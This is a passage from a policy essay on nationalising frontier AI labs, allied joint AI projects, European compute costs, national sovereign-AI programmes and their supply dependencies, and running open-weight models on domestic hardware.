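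Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that outsiders can't tell whether the labs are building an "extinction machine" or exaggerating its power to attract investors. Ackerman also attacks a draft bill backed by Anthropic, saying it would let a model kill up to 50 people before regulators could block its release. That reading goes too far, because a threshold for blocking a release doesn't make smaller harms legal. California's SB 53 also uses 50 deaths in its definition of a catastrophe.

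The complaint about secrecy is stronger, since Anthropic removed much of METR's most informative evidence from a public report. Nationalisation would give officials that evidence, but the public might not see any more of it. The US government, for example, classifies its own benchmark for frontier models.

Some industry leaders take nationalisation seriously. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* quotes Altman as saying it might be better if building AGI (artificial general intelligence) "were a government project". Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, warned other executives in June that supporters of nationalisation had the momentum.

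### Price, pace and power

The US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. Anthropic alone would cost $1.75 trillion at its value after the first day of trading, about a quarter of what the federal government spends in a year. The government would also have to honour or renegotiate the company's $895 billion of commitments, mostly for compute.

Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, suggest that if investors abandoned the two labs, the government could take them over and run their models for the public good. The shares would then cost little, but the public would have to cover the running costs just when investors had stopped believing that customers would. Google would still have a frontier lab, so the government would own two weakened competitors rather than the whole frontier.

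The US government may prefer to influence labs without buying them. Hammond, an analyst quoted in *What AI nationalization could really look like*, considers this "soft nationalization" much more likely than taking control because it is easier and cheaper.

Khanna mainly objects that AI is too many different things to nationalise at once. Data centres and chip factories raise supply issues that export controls and technical standards can address. Start-ups that build applications need competition and pose little catastrophic risk. The case for state ownership is strongest for frontier models, but even there Khanna expects government labs to be slower and less capable, because officials value caution and accountability over experiments that often fail. Khanna also rejects the nuclear comparison, for much the same reasons as Narayanan and Kapoor. He would have the state act as a referee and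 allow it to set up controlled trials of new tools.

For people who fear an accident, one reason to nationalise AI labs is to slow development. But this would only help for long if competitors slowed down too. If a national lab had a three-month lead and then advanced at half its previous speed, foreign labs that kept their pace would catch up in six months. Those labs might also slow down, since they learn from the leaders, but a government that nationalised its labs would still need an agreement with other states.

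Nationalisation would also remove a check on the government. Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on military use achieved little by itself, but it put the government's demands before the public and two courts. The managers of a state lab would probably have to obey or resign, and outsiders might never hear about it. An independent board could give them some protection. Sanders's commission has limits on dismissal for this reason, though the Trump administration has fought such limits in court.

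### A project shared among allies

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that the United States, its allies and private companies train frontier models together in a few heavily guarded facilities. Access to advanced chips would be the main reason to join. Regulators could stop a company from assembling a frontier-scale cluster unless it accepted oversight, and countries whose rules an international agency hadn't certified couldn't import the chips. The partnership would grow in five phases:

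1. The partners agree on a pilot project.
2. They carry it out.
3. They gradually invest more, based on what the pilot shows.
4. They bring the remaining frontier projects into the partnership.
5. They make agreements with adversaries.

The fourth phase would give the partners joint control over releases, so their voting rules would matter as much as their money. Until then, any lab outside the partnership could still release whatever it liked. Belfield argues that a joint project could be more secure and legitimate than one led by a technology company or a single state, and less threatening to other countries.

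Belfield also compares the supply chains for AI chips and nuclear material. Each good that the nuclear export regime controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Governments that controlled those companies could therefore decide where frontier training takes place.

The proposal relies on rising costs to make cooperation attractive. Belfield expected a frontier data centre in 2030 to need about five gigawatts and hundreds of billions of dollars of cumulative investment, more than almost any company could afford. But several companies are now planning at that scale, and Anthropic's commitments alone exceed it. If the leading labs don't need public money, the partnership has to rely on withholding chips. The US government can refuse export licences, but chip sales to American labs don't need an equivalent licence, so Congress would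 have to create one. Even then, labs could keep working for some time with the chips they already had.

After losing access to two Anthropic models in June, allied countries have more reason to want a guaranteed share in frontier AI and to distrust Washington's sole control of it. A partnership that let the United States exclude an ally without the others' consent would leave that ally no better protected than it is now.

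### How much would public money buy?

European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in November that Europe plans seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centres, for about €30 billion (Xinhua, *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team*, 2026). Anthropic alone spends roughly that much on compute in a year, while the centres should last several years. Over perhaps five years, they would cost €6 billion a year, about a sixth of Anthropic's spending, before running costs.

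At $38 billion per gigawatt, the usual cost of a large American site, the seven planned centres would have a combined capacity of just under one gigawatt. Woodward and Rogoyski describe an earlier version of the plan, with four or five centres of about 100,000 processors each. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 alone has about 550,000. European industry pays about twice as much for electricity as American industry, and Europe has to import the processors.

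A single gigafactory could still train a substantial model. If it had 100,000 chips, each twice as fast as an H100, and ran them at a quarter of their peak speed for 90 days, it would perform about 4 × 10^26 operations, slightly fewer than Grok 4's training required. Matching the leaders would be much harder, because the gigafactory would also have to run the experiments that use most of a lab's research compute, and European companies and universities would want to use it too. Europe would also have to pay for a larger run the following year.

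The cost of matching an older model falls quickly. Woodward and Rogoyski cite research showing that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a training run that cost $1.1 billion would cost about $140 million two years later, even if chips got no cheaper. A determined state can therefore build a model as good as last year's, but attackers and foreign competitors may be using a newer one.

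Public data centres may be more useful for overseeing labs than for competing with them. A government could reserve part of one for independent researchers who test models, which would reduce its dependence on experts at the labs. It could also make cheap compute conditional on publishing test results. Tech Policy Press suggests asking for shares in companies that benefit. These conditions would not bind a lab that rented its compute elsewhere.

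### What national programmes still depend on

The Sovereign AI Index, compiled by the Center for a New American Security, covers government efforts to gain more control over AI. Woodward and Rogoyski report that, according to the index, the United States and China have about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI and all 50 of the top-ranked foundation models. About 70% of the national projects in the index have at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for over two-thirds of the disclosed investment.

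| Country | What it is building | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| **UAE** | The Falcon open-weight models and a planned five-gigawatt campus | American chips, expertise and export conditions |
| **Saudi Arabia** | A state company, HUMAIN, with plans for 2.2 gigawatts of data centres | American technology and the rules attached to it |
| **India** | Models for Indian languages, such as Sarvam, for use in schools and health care | Foreign capital and chips |
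| **Japan** | Selected domestic models and compute as a fallback | Global supply chains |

Money doesn't remove these dependencies. The UAE has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI at home and abroad since early 2024, but it had to accept limits on cooperation with China to get American technology. CNAS concludes that national data centres mostly replace dependence on American cloud services with dependence on another part of the American supply chain. A government can seize a data centre on its own territory, which gives it more power than a contract with a foreign cloud company would, but it still can't make the next generation of chips.

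*The Global Rise of Public AI* (2025) argues that each country accepts different trade-offs. India has chosen smaller models that are useful to its own citizens over a place at the frontier, which makes reliance on foreign chips less of a problem. The UAE wants to be close to the frontier and has to accept more American conditions. China has gone furthest towards self-sufficiency. According to The Wire China, its government started a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) in 2025 to reduce reliance on foreign suppliers. The fund would cover Anthropic's compute for less than three months, so it can't finance frontier AI by itself, and China still relies on companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek.

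### Running a model without training one

A government can get much of the practical benefit of AI by controlling inference and leaving training to others. It can download an open-weight model, install it in a data centre subject to its own laws, and let hospitals or ministries use it. The developer has already paid for the experiments, the researchers and the training run. The government needs only enough hardware to serve its own users, and can start with a small installation.

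Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would fit in the memory of 20 Nvidia H200 chips, and using 32 chips per copy would leave room for users' requests. Woodward and Rogoyski put the capital cost of a 100,000-chip cluster at $3–5 billion, or $30,000–50,000 per chip. At $40,000 per chip, $100 million would buy 2,500 chips, enough for about 78 copies, each of which could serve many people at once. This fits their estimate that national inference capacity costs tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. They expect adapting a model to a national language to cost less than $10 million, and a capable testing programme to cost tens of millions a year.

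Nobody abroad can switch off a model that runs on a country's own machines. Having such a model would have helped European governments in June, when they lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 overnight. France's president warned afterwards that they couldn't build on models that might disappear so suddenly. Running models locally also keeps patients' records and government documents away from foreign companies.

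But the country still has to import replacement chips, and its model becomes outdated as newer ones are released. China could stop its labs from publishing newer models, and the United States could try to restrict their use. In July, after reports that Washington was considering such restrictions, 179 technology founders and companies asked it to leave American developers free to use open models. Two days later, companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta argued that defenders need open models as capable as the AI that attackers use. OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite in Washington that week.

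Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep their own copies of open-weight models, along with the hardware and staff to run them, because the websites that offer these models may stop doing so. Someone must also test each model, since its safeguards are easy to remove and its origins may raise security questions.

An older model can sort security alerts, review code and rank software patches by urgency. But a country that relies on one is most exposed when attackers have used a better model to find new flaws. Kimi K3 was well behind the strongest closed models at exploiting software flaws. A power company that could use only K3 might miss flaws that an attacker with a newer model would find, so the country would still need access to a foreign lab's latest model to protect its most important systems.
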